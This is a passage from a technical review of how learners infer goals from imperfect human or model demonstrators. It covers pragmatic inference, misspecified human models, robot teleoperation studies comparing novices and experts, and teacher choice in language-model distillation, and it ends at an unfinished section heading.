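Milli and Dragan also tested their ranking on demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, in which some people were only playing and others were showing a partner which colours were safe. The learner had to guess which of the eight sets of rules was true. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse learning from people who were playing than the literal learner did learning from people who were teaching.

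Surprisingly, the literal learner did at least as well as the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach. The difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the literal learner is better with such people. But the pragmatic learner did not show its expected advantage, even though researchers had fitted its model of teaching to this kind of behaviour.

In simulations with teachers who followed the equations, the pragmatic learner did better, so the problem was how real people taught. The performer model fitted 89.7 per cent of the people who were only playing better than the teacher model did, but the teacher model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those trying to teach. Each group had only about 30 people, so both percentages are rough.

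When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest performed, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's barely changed. They also let simulated people switch between teaching and performing from one step to the next. The pragmatic learner was 97 per cent accurate when everyone taught on half their steps, the single rate that best fitted the whole group, but 90 per cent accurate when each simulated person had the rate that best fitted one real person.

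Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic learner would have beaten the literal one. A mixture of teaching and performing therefore explains only part of the result with real people. People must also depart from the teaching model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify. The unexpected swerves in Ho and colleagues' first experiment may be one example.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

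Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic learner by giving it a more realistic model of people, one that mixes teaching with performing. This model predicted people's behaviour far better than either pure model, but the learner's inferences did not improve. They use a small example to explain how this can happen, which is easier to follow with cooks in place of their symbols.

Nine cooks each want salad or soup, and the learner sees only the first ingredient each one picks up. In two models, a cook who wants salad starts with spinach two times in three and tomato one time in three. The models differ on which ingredient a cook who wants soup is likely to pick up first.

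| First ingredient | Cooks who wanted salad | Cooks who wanted soup | Model 1's probability for soup cooks | Model 2's probability for soup cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinach | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomato | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bread | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the cooks' choices better, giving the nine choices together a probability four times as high as Model 2 does. But the learner needs to know what the cooks want. Spinach and bread settle that under either model, so only the three cooks who picked up a tomato matter. Starting from even odds, a learner with Model 1 thinks each of them is equally likely to want soup or salad. A learner with Model 2 gives soup a probability of 2/3, which is closer to the truth, since two of the three wanted soup. The probability of getting all nine goals right is (1/2)³, or 0.125, with Model 1 and (1/3)(2/3)², or 0.148, with Model 2. (The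 paper prints an exponent of 3 in the second product, which would reverse the result, but the correct figure supports its claim.)

Model 1 matches the soup cooks' behaviour perfectly. It does worse only because the learner starts from even odds when twice as many cooks wanted soup, and Model 2's error happens to cancel that mistake. Better prediction can also lead to worse inference when the starting odds are right. An inference depends only on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. A model can predict well overall by getting details right that are the same for every goal, such as which hand the cook uses, and still be wrong about how actions differ between goals.

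### Simulated teaching with many goals

Teaching looks better in simulations where software plays both teacher and learner. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. Often one movement satisfies several goals. Suppose the red and green blocks are together and the blue one is apart. A naive teacher moves blue next to red to show either "blue beside red" or "all three together". A pedagogical teacher shows the first goal by moving red away from green to join blue.

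The researchers trained the pedagogical teacher by giving it a bonus whenever it could work out its own goal from its movements. In 500 situations where two goals were easy to confuse, 9 per cent of its demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64 per cent for the naive teacher.

One kind of learner earned the same bonus. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call it pragmatic, but it has no model of the teacher and doesn't assume that anyone is teaching, so "self-checking" is a clearer name. It interprets a demonstration by finding the goal that would have made it move the same way. The bonus makes its movements differ more between goals, which makes this comparison more reliable. The score in the table is the share of goals the learner inferred correctly multiplied by the share it could reach.

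| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Score, 100 per goal | Score, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Naive, self-checking | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, self-checking | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Better teaching doubled the literal learner's score when demonstrations were scarce, which agrees with the middle step of Milli and Dragan's proof. With 100 demonstrations per goal, but not with 1,000, the self-checking learner did better with a naive teacher than the literal learner did with a pedagogical one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because self-checking doesn't mean assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. The experiment leaves out most of the problems that arise with people, since the teacher and learner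 were software of the same design and the teacher told the learner after each guess whether it was right.

A learner might also look for signs of teaching before assuming it. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) tried this with a box of coloured balls, most of them purple. If, five times in a row, the tutor made choices that would be unlikely by chance, the learner concluded that purple balls were useless for reaching any goal. This helped when the tutor was pedagogical, but a skilled performer would avoid useless balls too, so the test can't distinguish teaching from competence.

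### Mistakes that reveal a goal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner can gain more from a biased demonstrator than from one who never makes mistakes, provided the learner knows about the bias.

One of their examples is a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars whether they care a lot or a little about speed, so their driving doesn't reveal how much they care. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges. The researchers simulated drivers who planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and told the learner how far ahead each one planned. There were four possible reward functions, so guessing uniformly among them would give a log loss of 1.386.

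| Steps the driver plans ahead | Learner's log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The learner learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues got similar results in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. They tried eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. With seven of them, at the right strength, the learner inferred rewards better than it could from a perfect planner. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

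Even random mistakes can help a learner infer the reward. A perfect cook washes their hands every time, whether washing is better than wiping by one point or by two. A noisily rational cook at temperature 1 washes 73 per cent of the time if the difference is one point and 88 per cent if it is two. A learner that knows the temperature and watches for long enough can therefore tell how strongly the cook prefers washing. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems perfect behaviour carries no information about the reward, while noisily rational behaviour identifies it completely.

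A system trained to imitate the short-sighted driver would still learn to leave the road. The advantage also disappears when the learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator. When the researchers had the learner treat biased demonstrators as merely noisy, it often ended up further from the truth than if it had kept its starting beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes the walker is rational but noisy concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one, and it would become more confident of this each time the walker made the same choice.

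A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed the demonstrator's errors were random noise, and so did a learner that expected the wrong form of short-sightedness. An engineer may therefore need to know only that novices plan too few steps ahead, not exactly how many. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate, but their experiments used only simulated people.

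### How much a small error matters

Treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy is a large error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error could do as much harm. They measured a model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the action's real probability to its probability under the model.

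Their first theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to push a lever. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose reward function the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this demonstrator by adding a sharp preference for exactly the recorded actions. Such a person would often push the lever 31.4 per cent of the way but hardly ever 31.3, so the result is a warning about what can happen in principle.

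The second theorem rules out such people and gives a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward rises, it must not become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Most ordinary biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

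The bound is an upper limit on the error, so it is compatible with the findings on the nine cooks. A better model lowers the limit, but the actual error can still rise as long as it stays below it. The limit can also be very high. If a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step but the model assumes 0.9, and there are five actions and rewards of at most 1, the paper's formula allows a model error of up to 50. A model that gave all five actions equal probability could never be off by more than 1.61. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how errors grow with the bias than for predicting their size.

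Experiments were more reassuring. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft on a pad, and had a learner infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. The same pattern appeared with simulated demonstrators who had not finished learning the game. However, the learner had to infer only one number, and the "real" behaviour was a model trained on all ten players' flights.

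According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' result, since the reward function may be only slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the kinds of error that each standard model can tolerate.

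Misjudging a demonstrator's noise level is one of the milder errors. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this error multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor. If an expert acts at temperature 0.25 and the learner assumes 1, the inferred rewards are four times too large but keep their proportions. Given enough data, a robot that maximises them will do what the expert wanted, though the scale would matter if it had to weigh one person's wishes against another's. The paper also covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, in which case the learned reward works about as well in new settings as the expert's mistaken version would.

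### Demonstrators who are not yet expert

Novices improve with practice, so no single level of skill describes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that recommends films to someone still finding out which films they like. The service has data on what the person chooses but not on how much they enjoy it.

What the service can infer depends on how the person learns. If we assume only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the service can learn the best choice by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite. But however long it watches, it can't be sure of learning how much better the favourite is than anything else, because someone who settles on thrillers may stop choosing anything else. If the person instead becomes noisily rational as their estimates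 improve, they keep choosing other films at rates that reflect how much they like them. As with the noisy cook, these imperfect choices are informative, and the service can recover the person's values from their rates.

Several novices may also know different things. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace the formula for noisy choice with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. The learner rules out any reward function under which a demonstrator's behaviour would be worse than their limit allows, and keeps the rest.

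They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the journey. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far the best route fell short under the reward function the learner inferred.

| Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational model | 0.564 | 0.550 |
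| Limits on each demonstrator's error | 0.389 | 0.043 |

The standard method tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often. Of the 20 demonstrators, 19 walked past any given portal, so adding more people hardly helped. The new method combined what the demonstrators knew, even though none was close to expert. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a small language model on arithmetic examples from five simulated demonstrators, each able to use only one of five tools.

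The method needs someone to supply the limits. If a limit is too strict, the learner may discard the true reward function, and if it is too loose, the demonstrator's behaviour rules out very few reward functions. The researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Checking performance this way requires a way to recognise good performance without an expert.

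### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

A learner could try to avoid all these assumptions by inferring people's goals and their mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns it into actions. Any reward function can produce any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

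Consider a cook who always washes their hands after touching chicken. At least four explanations fit:

- The cook wants to avoid contamination and acts sensibly.
- The cook wants to spread contamination and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.
- The cook wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The cook values each action for its own sake, whatever it leads to.

Watching the cook in more kitchens doesn't help, because each explanation can match the cook's behaviour in all of them. Without further assumptions, whatever a robot does, some reward function that fits the cook's behaviour would make the robot's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

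Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. A program that already describes the cook's behaviour needs only a few more lines to specify that the cook wants nothing. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines. A preference for short programs therefore can't exclude the absurd explanations. It may even favour them, because a sensible account of a person has to specify the size of every bias, though this is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as reasonable.

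Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else has acted irrationally. The formula for noisy choice and Kim and colleagues' limits on error are both normative assumptions.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the problem can arise in an ordinary situation. They model a person who tries several options, sees whether each one works, and gradually comes to favour those that seem to work. Suppose the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. Options that really work 40 and 60 per cent of the time will seem to work 70 and 80 per cent of the time. This person's choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose options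 really work 70 and 80 per cent of the time. An observer that sees only the choices has to guess which person it is watching.

Confirmation bias makes people discount failures of an option they already trust. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone with a strong form of this bias may stick with an inferior option forever, so practice won't turn every novice into an expert. The theory of the film service doesn't cover people who do this, because their average loss never shrinks to zero.

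An observer that can intervene may be able to detect this bias by making the trusted option fail many times in a row and watching what the person does next. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test needs a finite number of failures, which the observer can calculate in advance, but each failure has a downside. The test also doesn't work for every bias, because someone who overlooks some successes but always notices failures will give up on the option as an unbiased person would.

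## Studies in which novices and experts teach robots

Roboticists often collect demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the movements and sensor readings. A novice in these studies usually knows how to do the task by hand, such as putting a mug in a box, but hasn't practiced doing it with the robot's controls. People can also count as experienced after fairly little practice. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) classed people as novices if they had recorded fewer than 20 demonstrations and as experienced if they had recorded at least 50.

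### What operator skill changes in the data

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators, who each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers published the data as robomimic and trained policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, on different parts of it. One kind of policy imitated the operator's response to the current situation, and another also had a memory of recent observations. The table gives the policies' success rates on two simulated tasks, moving a drink can between bins and fitting a square nut over a rod.

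| Training demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| 100 experienced plus 100 inexperienced | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Operator skill mattered most on the task that needed precision. Adding inexperienced operators' data to that of experienced operators made the policy without memory worse and the policy with memory slightly better, so whether to discard a novice's demonstrations depends on the type of policy being trained. More data did not make up for mixed skill. On the nut task, the policy with memory reached 84 per cent after 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, but 78 per cent after 300 from all six operators. There were only two operators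 at each skill level, so some of these differences may come from personal habits rather than skill.

Weaker operators took longer to finish, and people of different skill can also vary in how they solve a task. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) isolated the effect of that variation in a simulation where every demonstration succeeded. A script produced the demonstrations in sets of 30. In the consistent sets, the gripper took similar paths, approached at similar angles and moved with similar timing. In the other sets, one of these three varied. Policies trained on consistent sets succeeded in 87.5 per cent of attempts to grasp an object and 62.5 per cent of attempts to insert a peg. Varying the path, angle or timing lowered success by 70 percentage points on average, and no varied condition exceeded 12.5 per cent.

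These demonstrations performed the task faultlessly but were nearly useless for teaching it. This result applies to a learner with only 30 examples, but a learner with thousands might benefit from seeing several ways to grasp the same object.

### Mistakes and recoveries

Flawless demonstrations don't show a robot how to recover from mistakes, so some researchers also collect corrections. In *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), a person watches the robot work and takes over when it is about to fail. The researchers retrain the robot on the corrections and let it try again, so the next corrections address what it still gets wrong.

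They tested this on eight tasks, including hanging up a mug and making microwave popcorn. The starting policies succeeded 25.6 per cent of the time on average. Another 100 full demonstrations raised this to 58.3 per cent, while 100 episodes with corrections, collected over four rounds, raised it to 93.9 per cent. In a simulated task of opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6 to 30.4 per cent, while the corrections raised it to 90 per cent. In the two simulated tasks, a motion-planning program supplied the corrective movements and a person decided only when to step in, so those results provide little evidence of how well people steer robots.

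Three operators with different amounts of teleoperation experience also taught a robot to hang up a mug, in three rounds of 25 episodes each. The running share of time the operator spent in control fell from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent for the one who intervened most, from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent for another and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent for the third. This suggests that people don't need to be highly experienced to give useful corrections. But the figures don't measure how well each robot worked alone, and an operator who grew more tolerant of clumsy movements would also have intervened less.

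### What the operator sees and what the robot sees

A novice's success rate depends partly on the display. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had 18 novices and 4 experts steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Each person made 100 attempts, for a total of 2,200. The novices worked in three groups of six:

- One group saw the robot's hand as it really looks, which often hid the mug.
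- Another saw only coloured dots at the fingertips and finger joints.
- The last group saw the same dots, but only those on the thumb and index finger were coloured. The rest were grey.

Novices succeeded in 53.3 per cent of attempts when they saw the real hand and 73.5 per cent when they saw the simplified display of thumb and index finger. The experts, one of whom was the study's first author, saw the real hand and succeeded in 90.0 per cent. The simplified display also made novices' wrist movements more consistent. Across successful attempts, the jerkiness of these movements varied by 35 per cent of its average with the real hand and 25 per cent with the simplified display, close to the experts' 24 per cent. The display's coloured dots also brightened near the mug, which may explain part of the benefit.

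Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group, which removed any advantage from having more successes. One policy observed a cloud of points from a depth camera and the positions of the robot's joints. The other observed only the positions of the hand dots and two points on the mug. The table shows how often each policy finished within 400 time steps.

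| Who demonstrated, and what they saw | Success while demonstrating | Policy that observes the point cloud | Policy that observes the dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 53% | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all dots coloured | 59% | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index finger coloured | 74% | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real hand | 90% | 62% | 70% |

The novices with the highest success rate produced the weakest novice policy when the robot observed the point cloud (46.3 per cent) and the strongest when it observed the dots (57.3 per cent). Their lead with the dots was only one percentage point, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test whether the differences between groups were significant. The 11-point gain from switching to the dots policy is better evidence because it appeared in all five repetitions with different samples of demonstrations. But the two policies also used different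 neural networks, and the comparison covers only one task.

The researchers argue that operators respond to what they can see, so their behaviour looks inconsistent to a learner that can't see the same things. For example, a cook might turn down the heat when the oil sounds too loud. A robot with a camera but no microphone would see the cook act differently on two occasions when the pan looked the same. Sharing a view isn't enough, however. The novices who saw every dot in colour also saw what the second policy observed, but this didn't improve their data. Sumers and colleagues found that demonstrations worked well in their online games even when teacher and learner saw different things, though the learners in those games were people.

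### Estimating skill without being told

An engineer with demonstrations from hundreds of people rarely knows how good each person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate this from the demonstrations themselves. Their method, ILEED, needs to know only which demonstrations came from the same person, which is less than a source label would tell it. It assumes that everyone follows the same ideal policy with varying success:

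P(person takes action) = ρ × P(ideal policy takes action) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

The person's skill, ρ, runs from 0 for someone who acts at random to 1 for someone who follows the ideal policy. Suppose there are four possible actions and the ideal policy always takes the first. Someone with a skill of 0.8 takes it 85 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. Skill can vary with the situation, so the same person may have a high ρ for washing dishes and a low one for vacuuming.

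ILEED is given neither the ideal policy nor the demonstrators' skill levels. It estimates both, adjusting the estimates to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The policy it learns can outperform the best demonstrator, because it can learn dishwashing from one person and vacuuming from another. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames, with an average improvement of 7 per cent in the final reward.

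Several explanations may fit the same demonstrations, as with the noisy cook, whose skill and strength of preference a learner can't separate. The algorithm could overestimate how decisive the ideal policy is and underestimate everyone's skill to compensate. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this can't happen if certain conditions hold, one of which is that the algorithm starts with information about which skills each situation requires.

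ILEED also treats every mistake as random, so it can learn a false belief that many novices share. Suppose five cooks each prepare chicken ten times. Four always rinse it and one never does. If rinsing is ideal, ILEED can treat the fifth cook as choosing at random, and the probability of the data is (1/2)¹⁰. If not rinsing is ideal, it has to treat the other four that way, and the probability falls to (1/2)⁴⁰. ILEED will therefore learn to rinse chicken and will rate the fifth cook, who is right not to rinse, as the least skilled.

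*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) extends the approach to inferring rewards and distinguishes a demonstrator's precision from their accuracy. The four cooks who rinse would be precise but inaccurate. *REALM* (2026) applies the original formula to language models by treating each annotator's label as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for mistakes that aren't random. They assume that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, one good and one bad, in different proportions. Their algorithm trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Suppose Ana follows the good policy 90 per cent of the time and Ben 30 per cent, and each supplies the same amount of data. An action from the good policy then came from Ana with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3),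 or 0.75, and an action from the bad one with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.13. The classifier's predictions therefore help to sort the actions into two groups. The algorithm uses the groups to re-estimate how often each person follows each policy, then sorts the actions again.

The data don't identify which group is the expert one. If the labels were swapped, Ben would become the expert. Pan and colleagues solve this by asking a real expert to check between one and five actions. This takes little effort and supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs.

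In tests with six simulated demonstrators who followed the good policy between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm estimated their skill almost perfectly. It did less well when all six followed the good policy 5 to 15 per cent of the time, because they were too alike. At first, 43 to 79 per cent of the actions it labelled good were good. That rose to 88 per cent or more after the robot practised in the simulated environment and the algorithm refined its labels.

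The final policies earned far more reward than ILEED's, but ILEED's were trained without practice. The researchers had also built the data exactly as their method assumes, by mixing the actions of an early and a late version of the same software agent. Human novices are unlikely to share a single bad policy, since one may grip too hard while another turns too early.

### Training the demonstrators

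Engineers can also try to help people teach better. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) reports that users taught more efficiently when they could see how the robot's learning was progressing. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (Aoyama and Howard, 2021), a study of 32 novices, guidance and training cut the error in the robot's learned skill by up to 66.5 per cent.

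Sun and colleagues followed their simulation with an experiment on 20 novices, who moved real objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual robot gripper aligned with their fingertips. Everyone practised with 90 demonstrations, and half the novices also saw guidance during practice: a tube marking the path, colours showing whether the gripper was at a good angle, and a speed bar. The researchers then switched off the guidance, collected 30 new demonstrations per person for each task, and trained a separate policy on each set.

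| What the robot had to do | Taught by trained novices | Taught by untrained novices |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lift a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lift a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lift a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reach around an obstacle, two months later | 49% | 25% |
| Pick up fruit, two months later | 85% | 46% |

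Practice alone barely helped the untrained group. They succeeded at the task, since the researchers checked that every demonstration worked when the robot replayed it, but they lacked teaching skill, and repeating the task didn't give it to them. This separates task skill from teaching skill more cleanly than the studies of human teachers, where experts and beginners differed in many ways at once.

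The trained novices had learned habits that suit one learning algorithm on one robot. Experts had designed the guidance after testing what that algorithm needed, and a different algorithm might need different habits. Each group also had only ten people. However, the benefit carried over to objects and tasks that the guidance had not covered, and *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) found that guided novices also taught better on new tasks.

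While recording, another ten novices in Sun and colleagues' study received warnings about problems such as collisions and positions the robot couldn't reach. Their robots succeeded 20 per cent of the time with the prism, 27 per cent with the cube and never with the two objects. The warnings differed from the training in content as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback has to come before recording.

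In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) tried a system that combines video with measurements of the robot's movements. After each attempt, it gives the operator plain-language feedback on what went wrong and what to change. On 100 recorded attempts, it caught 24 of the 28 that an expert had judged failures and wrongly rejected 2 of the 72 successes.

Three novices then used a humanoid robot to pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it in a bin. The one who received feedback succeeded in 87 per cent of 30 attempts, while the other two succeeded in 67 and 53 per cent. Only one person received feedback, so the difference could easily be due to talent. The researchers did not train a robot on the recordings, so it is unknown whether the better-looking demonstrations would have taught it more.

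### Lay users and their own hands

If novices struggle mainly with the controls, one remedy is to remove them. In *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026), people do a task with their own hands while wearing a phone on a headband. Software converts their hand movements into movements of a two-fingered gripper and generates the images that the robot's cameras would have recorded.

Three adults aged 28 to 85 taught a robot to put a cube in a bowl. Each recorded 20 demonstrations with a desktop controller called a SpaceMouse, 20 with a Meta Quest 3 virtual-reality set and 20 by hand. The robot succeeded 45.6 per cent of the time when trained on the SpaceMouse demonstrations, 12.2 per cent on the Quest demonstrations and 86.7 per cent on the hand demonstrations. Results varied widely from person to person with the controllers, but were similar by hand. Everyone used their hands last, after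 practising the task with both controllers, which probably exaggerates the gain from demonstrating by hand. In a separate part of the study, expert users' hand demonstrations of the same task led to 96.7 per cent success on the same robot. The gap that expertise could explain was therefore only 10 percentage points, which is fairly small, at least on an easy task.

Three more people, aged 55 to 87, taught robots to pick up a tomato and put it down. Two worked in a laboratory fitted out as a home and one in a real kitchen. They also wore an armband that estimated their grip force from muscle activity. Including the estimated force in the training data improved success for all five combinations of person and robot, though the gain was smallest in the real kitchen. A camera can't measure how hard someone is squeezing a tomato, so here too, the demonstrations became more useful once the learner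 could detect what the demonstrator was doing.

### Whether people teach robots on purpose

Operators who record demonstrations for a robot know it will learn from them, but they may still only complete the task. Some older systems gave people explicit ways to teach. *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills* (2018) cites 2008 work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a teacher could suggest goals to the robot.

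More recent evidence suggests that people do adapt to a robot that seems to be learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies, the robot learned nothing and only followed a script, for example by moving its gaze as if it were paying attention. People still exaggerated their actions, changed their timing and modified their demonstrations in response. These adjustments couldn't help the robot learn, but they are good evidence that people intended to teach it.

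Small cues can change what people try to teach. Dallas and colleagues describe a study in which a robot either moved to a new position between demonstrations or stayed where it was. In both cases it learned only after the session ended, but people who saw it move attached more importance to varying their demonstrations. In another study, people gave redundant demonstrations when they couldn't see what the robot had learned, and better ones when it learned as they taught and asked for help. Dallas and colleagues took their 20 papers from a single reference list and call their review preliminary, so it shows that people adapt in these ways but can't establish how common this is.

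The exaggerated actions resemble the detours people made in laboratory grids when showing a partner the task. Exaggeration could help a robot that infers goals, but a robot that copies movements may do worse, because exaggerating only some demonstrations adds the kind of variation that ruined the policies in Sun and colleagues' simulation.

A pragmatic robot would face a different problem because people base their teaching on what they think the robot already understands. Someone who sees a robot's gaze follow a cup may conclude that it understands the cup and leave the step involving the cup out of the next demonstration. If the gaze was scripted, the robot has no such understanding, and it would be wrong to infer from the omission that the step doesn't matter.

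## Language-model experiments with stronger and weaker teachers

Robot researchers have to recruit every demonstrator, but language-model researchers can use other models, which also write much of the text developers now train on. In distillation, a teacher model writes answers and engineers train a student model to reproduce them. The answers usually include a chain of thought, which is the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. A researcher can give several teachers the same problems, train a fresh copy of the student on each teacher's answers, and keep everything else fixed. The teacher's test score measures its task expertise, and its student's score measures its teaching skill.

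### Eleven teachers and five students

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 55 pairings of teacher and student models. Eleven teachers each wrote out their reasoning on the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers trained five students on each teacher's answers, repeated the procedure three times, and averaged the students' scores on four mathematics tests. The table shows seven of the teachers and three of the students. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

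| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student: Qwen-3-14B | Student: LLaMA-3.1-8B | Student: Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
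| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |

Each of these students scored highest with a different teacher, and those three teachers' own test scores ranked fifth, sixth and eighth of the eleven. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, such as the one between 77.2 and 77.4. But the 3B student did clearly better with the smallest teacher, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, than with DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 100 times larger. Across all five students, the correlation between students' scores and their teacher's own score averaged only 0.23, and the correlation with the teacher's size averaged 0.01.

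Ability still mattered at the bottom of the range, where Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, the second-weakest solver, was the worst teacher for every student. Teachers from unfamiliar model families, such as GPT-OSS, also tended to teach poorly, but Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on family or size. The LLaMA student, for instance, did best with a Qwen teacher.

*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar result in a very different field. Across nine teachers, the correlation between the teacher's score and the student's was −0.07. The three highest-scoring teachers produced the students that ranked 1st, 7th and 10th of 11. The researchers tested each teacher on only 100 to 150 records, so this is weak evidence by itself.

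### Reasoning that a student can follow

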